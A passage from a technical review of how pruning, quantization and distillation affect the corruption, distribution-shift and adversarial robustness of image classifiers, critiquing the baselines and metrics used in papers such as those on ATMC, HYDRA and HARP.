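The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s. Then

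$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE^f_c,$$

usually written as a percentage. The reference network on ImageNet-C is AlexNet, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

Dividing by the reference network's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it gives extra weight to the easy ones. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a full-precision ResNet18 misclassified about 40% of brightened images and 80% of images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. If that network were the reference, removing one percentage point of error would lower the brightness score by 2.5 points and the impulse-noise score by 1.2.

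A network may also have a low mCE just because it is more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corruption errors before dividing.

### When pruning helped under corruption

Early results on how pruning affects robustness to corruption were discouraging. Hooker and colleagues gradually pruned a ResNet-50 during training and found that accuracy fell by as much as 40% on corrupted ImageNet images but fell little on clean ones. Liebenwein and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C.

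Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that the choice of pruning method was the cause. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with six pruning methods at five sparsities from 50% to 95%, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 750 pruned networks. They then compared plain accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with the average for the dense version.

| Methods | Procedure | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with dense |
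|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning; gradual magnitude pruning | Remove small weights once after training, or little by little during it | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding; learning-rate rewinding | Train fully, prune, go back to an earlier stage of training and repeat | Moderately higher |
| Edgepopup; biprop | Search for a good subset of random weights and never train the weights | Higher by more, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy |

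The second row involves much more training. Each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so reaching 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds. By Diffenderfer and colleagues' formula, that is about 14 times as many training steps as the dense ResNets had. A dense network trained for as long would have been a fairer comparison, though it might have overfitted.

Extra training on that scale can't explain the results for edgepopup and biprop, which leave the weights at their random starting values (biprop also reduces them to two values). But the training recipes also differed. For the study's small convolutional networks, the dense versions used the Adam optimizer without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), while the pruned versions used stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning also used the latter recipe and still lost robustness, so the recipe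 is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though it could explain part of it.

The researchers also checked that the gains weren't limited to the 15 corruptions. They added single-frequency wave patterns to the images, from broad bands to fine stripes, and measured the error at each frequency. With 80% of the weights removed from a small network called Conv8, edgepopup and biprop lowered the error at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 percentage points. The two traditional methods raised it by as much as 10 points. Conv8 is one of the networks whose dense version had the different recipe, so the 50-point figure may overstate the improvement.

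Pruning also combined well with data augmentation. A wide ResNet-18 with 96% sparsity, trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture, scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C. That was over two points better than a dense ResNeXt-29 with the same augmentation. Six such networks together reached 92.75%, slightly above the previous record of 92.17%, and took up 53.58 MB instead of 94.12 MB.

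The system that set this record runs only three of its six networks on each picture. Three were trained with AugMix and three with added noise. The system compares the frequencies in a batch of 100 test pictures with those in each kind of training picture, and uses the three networks whose training pictures match better. A camera that has to classify one picture at a time couldn't use this procedure as tested. The paper also acknowledges that the memory savings are theoretical until hardware can exploit the sparsity.

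### Separating compression from extra training

In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) concluded more generally that compression usually preserves or improves robustness to corruption. They adapted three ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compressed each in 15 ways, using 8-bit quantization, pruning to 50% sparsity, clustering (which makes the weights in a layer share 16 values) and combinations of these. On each dataset, 31 of the 45 compressed networks had an mCE of 100 or less.

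Here mean corruption error (mCE) is measured relative to the uncompressed version of the same network, so every uncompressed network scores 100. A VGG-19 with an mCE of 90 may therefore make far more mistakes on corrupted images than a MobileNetV2 with an mCE of 110.

The best result on CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-50 compressed with pruning, clustering and quantization together. It was 8.13 times smaller than the original and had an mCE of 76.7, meaning about 23% less error on corrupted images. But clean accuracy also rose from 88% to 92.67%, which is about 39% less error. The network got better at the task overall, and improved less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Most of the compression methods included another round of training, which the original didn't get.

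The study contains a partial check on this. Networks were trained in various ways and then, in a separate step, converted to 8-bit integers. The table gives the average mCE of the three architectures before and after conversion. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network trains.

| Training before conversion | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 100 → 105.5 | 100 → 109.0 |
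| Pruning | 88.0 → 94.0 | 98.0 → 105.4 |
| Clustering | 89.6 → 94.4 | 96.5 → 103.6 |
| Pruning and clustering | 88.9 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 102.6 |
| Quantization-aware | 88.1 → 141.8 | 94.6 → 117.2 |
| Clustering, quantization-aware | 89.9 → 89.7 | 98.7 → 98.6 |
| Pruning, quantization-aware | 88.9 → 88.8 | 97.1 → 97.3 |
| All three | 92.2 → 92.1 | 100.5 → 101.2 |

Quantizing the original network, the only compression here without further training, raised the error on both datasets. Quantizing after pruning or clustering also raised the error. Quantization did almost no harm when the preceding training had simulated the rounding, except in the fifth row, where clean accuracy also collapsed, so something probably went wrong. The gains in the study therefore seem to come largely from the additional training. A control with the same fine-tuning and no compression would show whether they do.

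Da Silva and colleagues' Pareto front also needs correcting. They state that no MobileNetV2 is on the CIFAR-10 front for accuracy, mCE and compression ratio, but their table of extremes lists a MobileNetV2 with the highest accuracy, 94.34%. Another network could dominate it only if it had the same accuracy, so unless there is an exact tie, the MobileNetV2 belongs on the front.

### Pictures from a different camera

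Another kind of shift occurs when the training pictures come from one source and the pictures in use come from another. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers of office objects on product photographs from Amazon, webcam pictures or pictures from a digital SLR camera, and tested them on the two sources they hadn't trained on. These are average accuracies in per cent, over the three sources for familiar pictures and all six shifts for unfamiliar ones:

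| Network | Weights (millions) | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense | 11.19 | 91.02 | 68.76 |
| ResNet-18, filters pruned | 4.51 | 88.26 | 66.24 |
| ResNet-34, dense | 21.30 | 91.50 | 72.34 |
| ResNet-34, filters pruned | 11.19 | 89.72 | 62.65 |
| ResNet-34, filters pruned | 4.51 | 77.84 | 29.86 |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-34 | 11.19 | 93.05 | 70.25 |

Testing only on images from the training source would badly understate the accuracy lost to pruning. Pruning ResNet-34 to 4.51 million weights lowers accuracy by 14 points on that source and by 42 points on the others. The smaller ResNet-18, pruned to the same size, is 36 points more accurate than the pruned ResNet-34 on those other sources.

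The researchers conclude that distilled networks are much more robust than pruned ones. But each distilled student started as an intact small network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas heavy pruning removed most of what the large network had learned from ImageNet. The office dataset has only a few thousand pictures, too few to make up for that loss. The three distilled ResNet-18s averaged 69.3% on unfamiliar sources, barely above the 68.76% of a ResNet-18 without distillation. Most of the advantage over pruning therefore comes from starting with a small pretrained network.

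For networks trained on the Amazon pictures, eight-bit quantization lowered accuracy on two unfamiliar sources by only about 1.2 points. Pruning a ResNet-50 to about half its size lowered accuracy on the same sources by 13 points.

### Lower precision: better under attack, worse under corruption

Xiao and colleagues found that quantizing ImageNet classifiers to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits had opposite effects on robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. They tried four architectures and three quantization methods at each bit width, and 36 of the 48 combinations trained successfully. None of the networks had adversarial training. The results below, in per cent, are for a ResNet18 quantized with LSQ, which learns the width of the rounding steps. "All attacks" counts a picture as correct only if the network withstands FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD in three norms, each at its smallest budget.

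| Test | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.97 | 70.52 | 71.10 | 71.31 | 71.06 |
| FGSM, 0.5/255 | 46.85 | 35.95 | 32.24 | 31.07 | 26.36 |
| PGD, 0.5/255 | 33.01 | 21.27 | 17.54 | 16.21 | 13.96 |
| All attacks | 3.73 | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 26.42 | 30.95 | 31.67 | 31.70 | 32.78 |

The 2-bit network scores 6.4 points lower than the full-precision network on corrupted images, partly because it is also less accurate on clean ones. The full-precision network keeps 46% of its clean accuracy under corruption. If the 2-bit network kept the same share, it would score 30.4% on corrupted images, so about 2.4 points of the deficit come from lower clean accuracy and 4 points from extra sensitivity to corruption. At 8 bits, the whole deficit is only about one point.

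For someone installing an 8-bit network, a change in the software that resizes images may matter more than the more dramatic tests. Switching to nearest-neighbour interpolation, a crude resizing method, lowered the accuracy of the full-precision ResNet18 by 1.9 points, the 8-bit LSQ version by 5.2 and the 2-bit version by 6.5. If rounding caused this, the 8-bit network's drop should be much closer to the full-precision network's than to the 2-bit network's. More likely, the quantized networks adapted to the resizing method used in their further training.

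The apparent gain under attack may partly be gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make an attack fail. Xiao and colleagues don't discuss this, but their results suggest it. The 2-bit network is 19 points more accurate than the full-precision one under PGD, but only 2.4 points more accurate under all attacks together. Another 2-bit ResNet18, quantized with the simpler DoReFa method, is 6.4 points less accurate than the LSQ one under PGD but 1.8 points more accurate under all attacks. The combined test includes other norms, so the drops in accuracy don't measure masking alone. But they also report that LSQ does better than the other methods under FGSM and PGD and worse under AutoAttack, and those three attacks use the same norm.

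Masking probably isn't the full explanation. A 4-bit ResNet50 scored 13.71% under all attacks, against 3.01% at full precision, and AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Some masking could still affect this result, but rounding may also have a real effect on robustness. A 2-bit activation can take only four values, so a tiny change to the picture often won't push it from one value to the next, while a larger change will. Shen and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues for this pattern, in which quantized networks are more robust to small perturbations and less robust to large ones.

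Gradient masking can't affect the corruption scores, because the corrupted pictures don't depend on the network's gradients. But the corruptions change the pictures much more than the attacks do. Even mild noise is about 40 times the size of the 0.5/255 budget. The opposite results might therefore be due as much to the size of the change as to its kind. To separate the two, researchers could scale the corruptions down to the size of the attacks, and test adversarially trained quantized networks with transfer and gradient-free attacks over a range of budgets.

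## What the compressed model is compared with

An evaluator who has settled on a size measure, an attack and a set of permitted changes still has to choose what to compare the compressed network with. Each possible baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| The dense network | How much accuracy does compression cost? |
| A small dense network trained from scratch | Is it worth starting from a large network? |
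| Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero | Does a more elaborate rule choose better weights? |
| Random pruning | Does it matter which weights go? |
| The same procedure without its new part | Does the new part cause the gain? |

Each answer is only clear if the networks differ in nothing else.

### The ATMC experiment

In 2019, Gui and colleagues published an early experiment comparing several of these baselines with ATMC, a method that prunes, factorizes and quantizes a network during adversarial training. ATMC limits both the number of nonzero weights (k) and the number of different values they take.

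It is hard to meet both limits at once, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights, θ for the first limit and θ′ for the second. In each round it attacks some pictures, changes θ to lower

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta' + u\|^2$$

and sets all but the k largest entries of θ to zero. Here u is a running total of the differences between the copies, and ρ sets how strongly they pull each other together. The round ends by sorting the entries of θ + u into clusters of similar values, which gives the new θ′. This way of splitting a problem is the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM.

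The experiment covered four datasets, with the same PGD attack in training and testing:

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Dense clean accuracy | Budget | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 430,000 | 99.32% | 76/255 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet34 | 21 million | 93.67% | 4/255 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet34 | 21 million | 73.16% | 4/255 | 7 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 11 million | 95.25% | 4/255 | 7 |

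Gui and colleagues knew of no existing method with the same aim, so they built their own baselines from familiar parts:

- **NAP** uses ordinary training, magnitude pruning and ordinary fine-tuning, with no defence.
- **DA** is a dense network with adversarial training.
- **AP** prunes the DA network by magnitude and fine-tunes it on attacked pictures.
- **ALR** does the same with low-rank factorization in place of pruning.
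- **Aℓ0** starts from the same dense network as AP but prunes and trains together, keeping only the largest weights as training goes on.

NAP had the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its robust accuracy fell sharply. Aℓ0 and 32-bit ATMC, which train and compress at the same time, did better than AP and ALR, which train and compress in separate steps. With very few weights left, ATMC stayed close to the dense DA network, and its 8-bit version remained competitive. On CIFAR-10, Gui and colleagues also tried PGD at 2/255 and 8/255 and two other attacks, and 32-bit ATMC beat AP at every model size.

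They concluded from the NAP curve that ordinary compression can badly damage robustness, but the low robust accuracy may be due to the missing defence instead. The figure doesn't include a dense network without a defence as a control, and such a network would probably have had almost no robust accuracy for compression to reduce. In another experiment from the same year, described below, ordinary dense ResNets had 0.00% accuracy under PGD, though at a perturbation size of 8/255.

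Gui and colleagues also trained and tested at the more usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These are the clean and robust accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | 0.5% of weights left | 0.3% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 72.96 / 45.69 | 69.05 / 42.47 | 55.10 / 33.98 |
| Aℓ0 | 75.63 / 48.13 | 71.69 / 45.59 | 55.64 / 35.32 |
| ATMC, 32 bits | **75.69 / 48.75** | **72.19 / 46.45** | **56.78 / 36.08** |
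| ATMC, 8 bits | 74.86 / 48.10 | 71.68 / 44.86 | 55.88 / 35.29 |

Compared only with AP, 32-bit ATMC looks 2.1 to 4.0 points more robust. But Aℓ0 achieves 64% to 80% of the same gain over AP, so most of the gain seems to come from training and pruning together. The remaining 0.6 to 0.9 points may come from the factorized form of the weights. That difference is little more than the standard error of a single score on 10,000 images, although ATMC scores higher than Aℓ0 at all three sizes.

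The factorized form seems to matter more under extreme compression. On a ResNet101 at 4/255 with 0.08% of the weights left, robust accuracy was 32.54% for AP, 40.24% for Aℓ0 and 43.47% for ATMC. With 10% of the weights left, the methods performed similarly. Under WRM, an attack that penalizes large changes instead of forbidding them, all four were within 2.2 points of each other, and AP was slightly ahead of Aℓ0.

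In another control, on SVHN, Gui and colleagues rounded the 32-bit ATMC network to 8 bits after training, using evenly spaced values. Its robust accuracy was one point lower than that of 8-bit ATMC with 1% of the weights left, and five points lower with 0.1% left. 8-bit ATMC learns the rounding during training and also allows unevenly spaced values, so this control doesn't show which of the two differences helps.

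### Pruning a large network or training a small one

The most important baseline missing from the ATMC figure is a small dense network. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, where they varied the width of each network (the number of filters in every layer). At one-sixteenth of the width, a layer has about 1/256 of the weights.

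One set of networks was trained from scratch at each width on adversarial images. The other set was made by pruning filters from full-width networks with ADMM during adversarial training. Filter pruning leaves an ordinary narrow network, so the two sets have the same shapes. The results are for CIFAR-10 and give clean accuracy first, then accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Width | ResNet, from scratch | ResNet, pruned | LeNet, from scratch | LeNet, pruned |
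|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.17 / 37.99 | 10.00 / 10.00 | 51.28 / 31.30 |
| 1/8 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 71.80 / 42.86 | 55.03 / 33.29 | 62.10 / 35.55 |
| 1/4 | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 | 65.01 / 36.30 | 70.59 / 37.93 |
| 1/2 | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 | 72.80 / 37.67 | 71.93 / 39.00 |
| Full | 82.71 / 49.31 | – | 74.91 / 38.65 | – |

The pruned network is more robust in every row. Its lead ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 points, excluding the LeNet that failed to train. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, and at half width the LeNet trained from scratch has higher clean accuracy, so neither LeNet is better on both measures there. Filter pruning also did worst of the three kinds of pruning that Ye and colleagues tried, so a network pruned by removing single weights might have had a larger lead.

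On MNIST, the two narrowest networks trained from scratch scored 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits. The test set has 1,135 ones among its 10,000 digits, so a network that always answers "1" gets exactly this score. A network of the narrowest width, pruned from one eight times as wide, scored 97.31% on clean digits and 92.16% on attacked ones. Suitable weights therefore exist for a network of this shape, but training from scratch did not find them. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that training gets stuck better than their other explanation, that the narrowest network lacks the capacity for robustness.

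They tried to get it unstuck with seven ways of setting the starting weights, several optimizers and ten random seeds. Only two combinations worked. With one of these, only one run in ten succeeded, and the accuracy was still much lower than the pruned network's.

Ye and colleagues also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network contains a small one that can train well alone from the large network's starting weights. They gave small networks some of a large network's starting weights and concluded that this wasn't enough for them to train well, but the results in their table are more mixed. The narrowest network failed every time. One network twice as wide succeeded, with 90.19% robust accuracy. At half of full width, inherited starting weights gave 95.49%, pruning gave 95.44% and ordinary starting weights gave 93.51%.

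Ye and colleagues trained the scratch networks on CIFAR-10 reasonably well. They used 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and a high initial learning rate, and doubled the training time if the loss was still falling. But they chose which point in training to report by the loss on the test images, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

Sehwag and colleagues later compared several baselines for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 in one table. Their method, HYDRA, learns an importance score for each weight from adversarial images. The dense network has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

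| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |
| Magnitude pruning | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| HYDRA, random starting scores | 74.8 / 45.2 | 72.5 / 42.3 | 65.4 / 36.8 |
| HYDRA | **80.5 / 49.5** | **78.9 / 48.7** | **73.2 / 41.7** |

At 99% sparsity, a network pruned with HYDRA is 17.1 points more robust than the network trained from scratch. Plain magnitude pruning accounts for 9.5 of those points, so HYDRA adds the other 7.6.

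The third row shows HYDRA with random starting scores. Normally the scores start in proportion to the weights, so within each layer HYDRA begins as magnitude pruning and then improves the choice of weights to prune. With random scores, it does worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity, and better only at 99%. Sehwag and colleagues say that random scores do even worse than training from scratch, but in this row they do 12 points better at 99% sparsity.

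None of these main comparisons includes random pruning. Starting HYDRA from random scores isn't a substitute, because HYDRA then optimizes them. A proper test would remove weights at random, keep the same number in each layer as the method under test, and fine-tune the network in the same way. If the randomly pruned network did nearly as well, the careful choice of weights would matter less than how many each layer keeps.

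### How the drop from the dense model can reverse a ranking

Authors often report how much robust accuracy pruning costs. This seems fairer than comparing the pruned networks directly, since it allows for differences in the dense networks, but it can rank the methods almost backwards. Piras and colleagues give AutoAttack scores for the dense networks behind five of the methods in their benchmark. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

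| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | **0.74** |
| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 | 2.40 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 3.58 |
| HARP | 49.48 | **45.40** | 4.08 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | 4.13 |

RADMM, the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, has the smallest drop in robust accuracy, and HARP has one of the largest. HARP's pruned network is still 1.72 points more robust than RADMM's, because its dense network was 5.06 points more robust. MAD has the second-smallest drop but the lowest robust accuracy after pruning. Expressing the drop as a percentage still ranks RADMM above HARP, since RADMM keeps 98% of its dense network's robust accuracy and HARP keeps 92%.

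Of the two numbers, only the final accuracy matters to someone choosing a network to deploy, but neither is enough for choosing a pruning method. HARP's final accuracy is partly due to its better dense network, not to how it prunes. The drop may also depend on the dense network, because a highly robust network may be harder to prune than a mediocre one. Running every method on the same dense network solves both problems. The reversal also depends on the sparsity. At 99%, HARP loses 3.98 points and RADMM loses 7.21, so HARP is better on both measures.

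### A cheap baseline with better-chosen layers

Piras and colleagues found that researchers who proposed elaborate pruning methods rarely compared them with a simple rule, so they tested magnitude pruning, first with the same sparsity in every layer and then with sparsities chosen by layer-wise adaptive magnitude pruning (LAMP).

LAMP gives each weight a score, its square divided by the sum of the squares of all weights in its layer that are at least as large:

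$$\text{score}(w_i) = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{j:\,|w_j| \ge |w_i|} w_j^2}.$$

LAMP then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. In a layer with weights 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 9/9 = 1, 4/13 = 0.31 and 1/14 = 0.07. A layer with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same scores, so LAMP doesn't empty a layer just because all its weights are small. Within a layer, larger weights always score higher, so this is still magnitude pruning. LAMP only changes how many weights each layer keeps, and calculating that number takes no training.

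The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The last column is a count against the benchmark's ten specialised methods.

| Network | Sparsity | Same in every layer | LAMP | Methods that LAMP beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 5 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 2 |
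| VGG16 | 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 5 |

For ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, LAMP adds 6.94 points and beats PwoA, MAD, Li20, RST and TwinRep. RobustBird and RADMM beat it by less than a quarter of a point. MAD and RST would still be below LAMP here after correcting for the benchmark's shortfalls on them.

The best methods are much more robust than this baseline. On ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, HARP is 8.5 points more robust than LAMP and 15.5 points more robust than magnitude pruning that prunes every layer equally. Comparing HARP only with the weaker baseline would therefore make its advantage look nearly twice as large.

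Piras and colleagues give no clean accuracies for this test, so it can't show whether LAMP dominates any of the five. The test also compares networks at equal sparsity, but LAMP may keep more weights in the early layers, where each weight requires more arithmetic.

### Advantages that have nothing to do with pruning

*Extra training data* can produce most of a lead. Sehwag and colleagues normally used a form of adversarial training with additional unlabelled pictures, while Ye and colleagues had used Mądry's original version. For VGG16, the choice changes the dense network's robust accuracy from 44.2% to 51.9%. Sehwag and colleagues therefore also ran HYDRA with the older training and Ye's dense network, which makes it possible to see how much the training matters:

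| Robust accuracy | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM pruning, older training | 44.4 | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| HYDRA, older training | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.9 |
| HYDRA, newer training | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

With equal training, HYDRA leads by 0.7 points at 90% sparsity and by 3.8 points at 99%, so its advantage is more convincing at 99%. The gaps between the first and last rows are larger, at 5.1 and 7.6 points, because those rows also differ in training.

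*Longer training* can favor the pruned network in a comparison with the dense one. In HYDRA's usual recipe, the dense network trains for 100 epochs. The pruned network starts from those weights and trains for 20 more epochs on the scores and 100 on fine-tuning, for a total of 220. Some pruned networks in these experiments are slightly more robust than the dense network they came from, possibly because of the additional epochs. Training the dense network for another 120 epochs would test this. The dense network might not improve, since adversarial training is prone to overfitting, and pruning would then be a more likely explanation. HYDRA had no such advantage over ADMM pruning, which used 100 epochs for the pruning step alone.

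*A stronger teacher* helps methods that use distillation, such as PwoA. In the benchmark, PwoA's teacher was HARP's dense ResNet18, which had 49.48% robust accuracy, while MAD started from a dense network with 43.50%. PwoA's lead of 4.25 points over MAD at 90% sparsity may therefore be largely due to HARP's dense network. Such a teacher does not guarantee a good result, however. On VGG16, PwoA again learned from HARP's dense network, which had 45.09% robust accuracy, but reached only 30.49%.

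*Unequal tuning* is harder to detect, because authors usually know their own method best. The clearest sign is a baseline that has failed to train. At 99% sparsity on MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be compact, ADMM pruning scored 10.0% on both clean and attacked images. HYDRA's 16.4-point lead there shows that ADMM failed with those settings, but not how well it could do with others.

Failed baselines also inflate averages. Sehwag and colleagues report a mean gain of 5.1 points in robust accuracy over magnitude pruning across 48 comparisons, with a maximum of 34.1. In six of these comparisons, magnitude pruning scored exactly 10.0% or 19.6% on both clean and robust accuracy, the scores a network gets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, respectively, by giving every image the same label. The maximum gain comes from one of these six. Without them, the mean gain is still a substantial 4.4 points.

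A neutral benchmark still has this problem, because its organisers have to adapt code that others wrote. For example, Piras and colleagues extended the method Li20 to SVHN. When sparsity rose from 90% to 95%, the robust accuracy of its ResNet18 fell from 43.62% to 19.98%, and its clean accuracy fell from 89.95% to 55.04%. The accuracies of most other methods barely changed between those sparsities, so the settings used for Li20 may have caused the drops.

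### Baselines in recent papers

A few papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of baselines is still uneven, though they are too few to show what the whole field does. He and Chen (January 2026) compare their method, C-SAM, with dense networks and magnitude pruning (each with and without adversarial training), HYDRA, and a later version of FlyingBird. They retrained the pruning baselines on the same enlarged image set as C-SAM, so C-SAM had no advantage over them from extra training images. They also tested C-SAM with parts removed one at a time. Their baselines don't include random pruning or a small dense network.

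Their robustness test, unlike those above, counts a picture as certified if the network's label is likely to stay correct in at least 99.9% of altered versions, such as the same face with a wider smile. HYDRA and FlyingBird are at a disadvantage on it because they train against small pixel changes. The score comes from only 100 test pictures, so its standard error is 4 to 5 percentage points.

The paper's largest reported gain is 42 points, for GoogLeNet on celebrity faces with half the weights removed, where C-SAM scored 49% and magnitude pruning scored 7%. But magnitude pruning had cut clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, a surprisingly large loss at 50% sparsity. The dense GoogLeNet scored 22%, 27 points below C-SAM.

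For ResNet-18, the same table gives C-SAM 74%, the dense network 66% and magnitude pruning 54%. Comparing it with the paper's main table shows that the two baselines had 1,000 added training images and C-SAM had 4,000. C-SAM scores 74% with either number, so the mix-up only lowers the baselines' scores. With 4,000 added images, the dense network reaches 71% and magnitude pruning 66%. C-SAM then leads the dense network by three points, and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower.

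Of the two 2025 studies discussed earlier, *S2AP* better isolates its own contribution, because it compares the same pruning method with and without its new step. Da Silva and colleagues had no dense baseline that received the same additional training.

A small dense network would be an especially useful comparison to add to He and Chen's filter-pruning experiments, because it is easy to train a narrower ResNet-18 from scratch on the same images. Ye and colleagues found that pruned networks usually beat small dense ones under pixel attacks, though sometimes by less than a point. This result may not hold for changes to what the image shows, such as a wider smile.

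## Why curves from different papers cannot simply be overlaid

Someone looking for the smallest robust network for CIFAR-10 might start by copying scores from several papers onto one plot. Two of the points would be these:

| | ATMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet18 |
| Weights kept | 0.5%, about 106,000 | 1%, about 112,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 75.69% | 83.11% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 48.75% | 45.50% |
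| Attack | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack |
| Tested by | Gui and colleagues, who invented ATMC | Piras and colleagues, using HARP's code |

The ATMC and HARP networks were tested with different attacks, so their robust accuracies are not directly comparable, even though ATMC dominates HARP on a plot of robust accuracy against number of weights. ATMC has slightly fewer weights, and its robust accuracy is 3.25 points higher, more than four times the standard error of the difference.

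In the audit of pruning papers described earlier, the published PGD scores were 1.7 to 6.4 points above the benchmark's AutoAttack scores. Subtracting those amounts from ATMC's score gives a range of 42.4% to 47.1%, which includes HARP's 45.50%.

Comparing PGD scores instead reverses the order. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), which introduced HARP, reports 50.36% under PGD for a ResNet18 with 99% sparsity. The table doesn't name the dataset, but the clean accuracy of 80.25% fits CIFAR-10 and is too low for SVHN. The attack on HARP took ten steps of 2/255, while ATMC faced seven steps of about 1.4/255, calculated from the formula that Gui and colleagues give. HARP scored 1.6 points more than ATMC under what was probably the stronger attack.

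The order of HARP and ATMC is still uncertain, because HARP's score varies between training runs. *S2AP* retrained HARP at this sparsity and reports a score of 42.24% under AutoAttack, just below the estimated range for ATMC.

It is also uncertain which network is smaller, because HARP's has more nonzero weights but may need slightly less storage. ATMC splits each layer into three matrices, so its nonzero weights have at least three times as many possible positions. If the positions are random and each weight takes 32 bits, the entropy formula from the section on efficiency gives at least 4.54 million bits for ATMC and 4.48 million for HARP.

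### What has to match

Someone choosing between two finished networks only needs both to be measured with the same test images, attack, attack budget and unit of size. The architectures can differ, as with a ResNet34 and a ResNet18. Someone who wants to know whether ATMC compresses better than HARP also needs the architecture, training and starting network to be the same, because a difference in any of these could explain a difference in the results.

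Some mismatches are easy to correct after publication and others are impossible to correct without new training:

| Mismatch | What it takes to correct it |
|---|---|
| Sparsity in one paper, compression ratio in another | Arithmetic, if both papers define their terms |
| Number of weights in one paper, bits or multiply-adds in another | The number of remaining weights in each layer |
| Different accuracy measures | The network's answers, or its accuracy for each class |
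| Different attacks or test budgets | The saved network |
| Different architectures, training pictures, training budgets or retraining | New training |
| A lucky or unlucky training run | Several new training runs |

Zhao and Wressnegger's "compression rate" is the share of weights kept, which is easy to convert. Their SVHN scores are harder to convert because they use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the ten digits so that common digits don't count more. A network that answers "1" for every SVHN picture has an ordinary accuracy of 19.6% and a balanced accuracy of 10%. Converting between the two measures requires the results for each digit.

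Anyone with the saved ATMC and HARP networks could run AutoAttack on them to find out which are more robust at ε = 8/255. They would have to repeat the test at other values of ε, since the ranking of pruning methods can change as ε grows.

### The shape of a curve depends on the dataset

A tempting way to compare results from different datasets is to divide each score by the dense network's score, so that every curve starts at 100%. This would only work if the curves then had the same shape. The benchmark by Piras and colleagues shows that they don't, even for a single method. These are robust accuracies in per cent, with HARP before the slash and HYDRA after it:

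| Dataset | Network | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 45.40 / 43.34 | 45.69 / 42.45 | 45.50 / 38.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42.83 / 43.81 | 41.21 / 42.61 | 42.02 / 35.56 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 45.39 / 44.12 | 45.95 / 45.29 | 34.42 / 34.20 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 44.00 / 45.85 | 44.17 / 44.57 | 44.36 / 40.30 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 23.35 / 21.36 | 22.88 / 19.71 | 12.56 / 10.37 |

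HARP's curve for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is flat, but on ImageNet, a ResNet50 pruned with HARP loses nearly half its robust accuracy between 90% and 99% sparsity. The number of remaining weights can't explain this difference by itself, because at 99% sparsity the ResNet50 keeps about 256,000 weights, more than twice as many as the ResNet18, although it has to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten.

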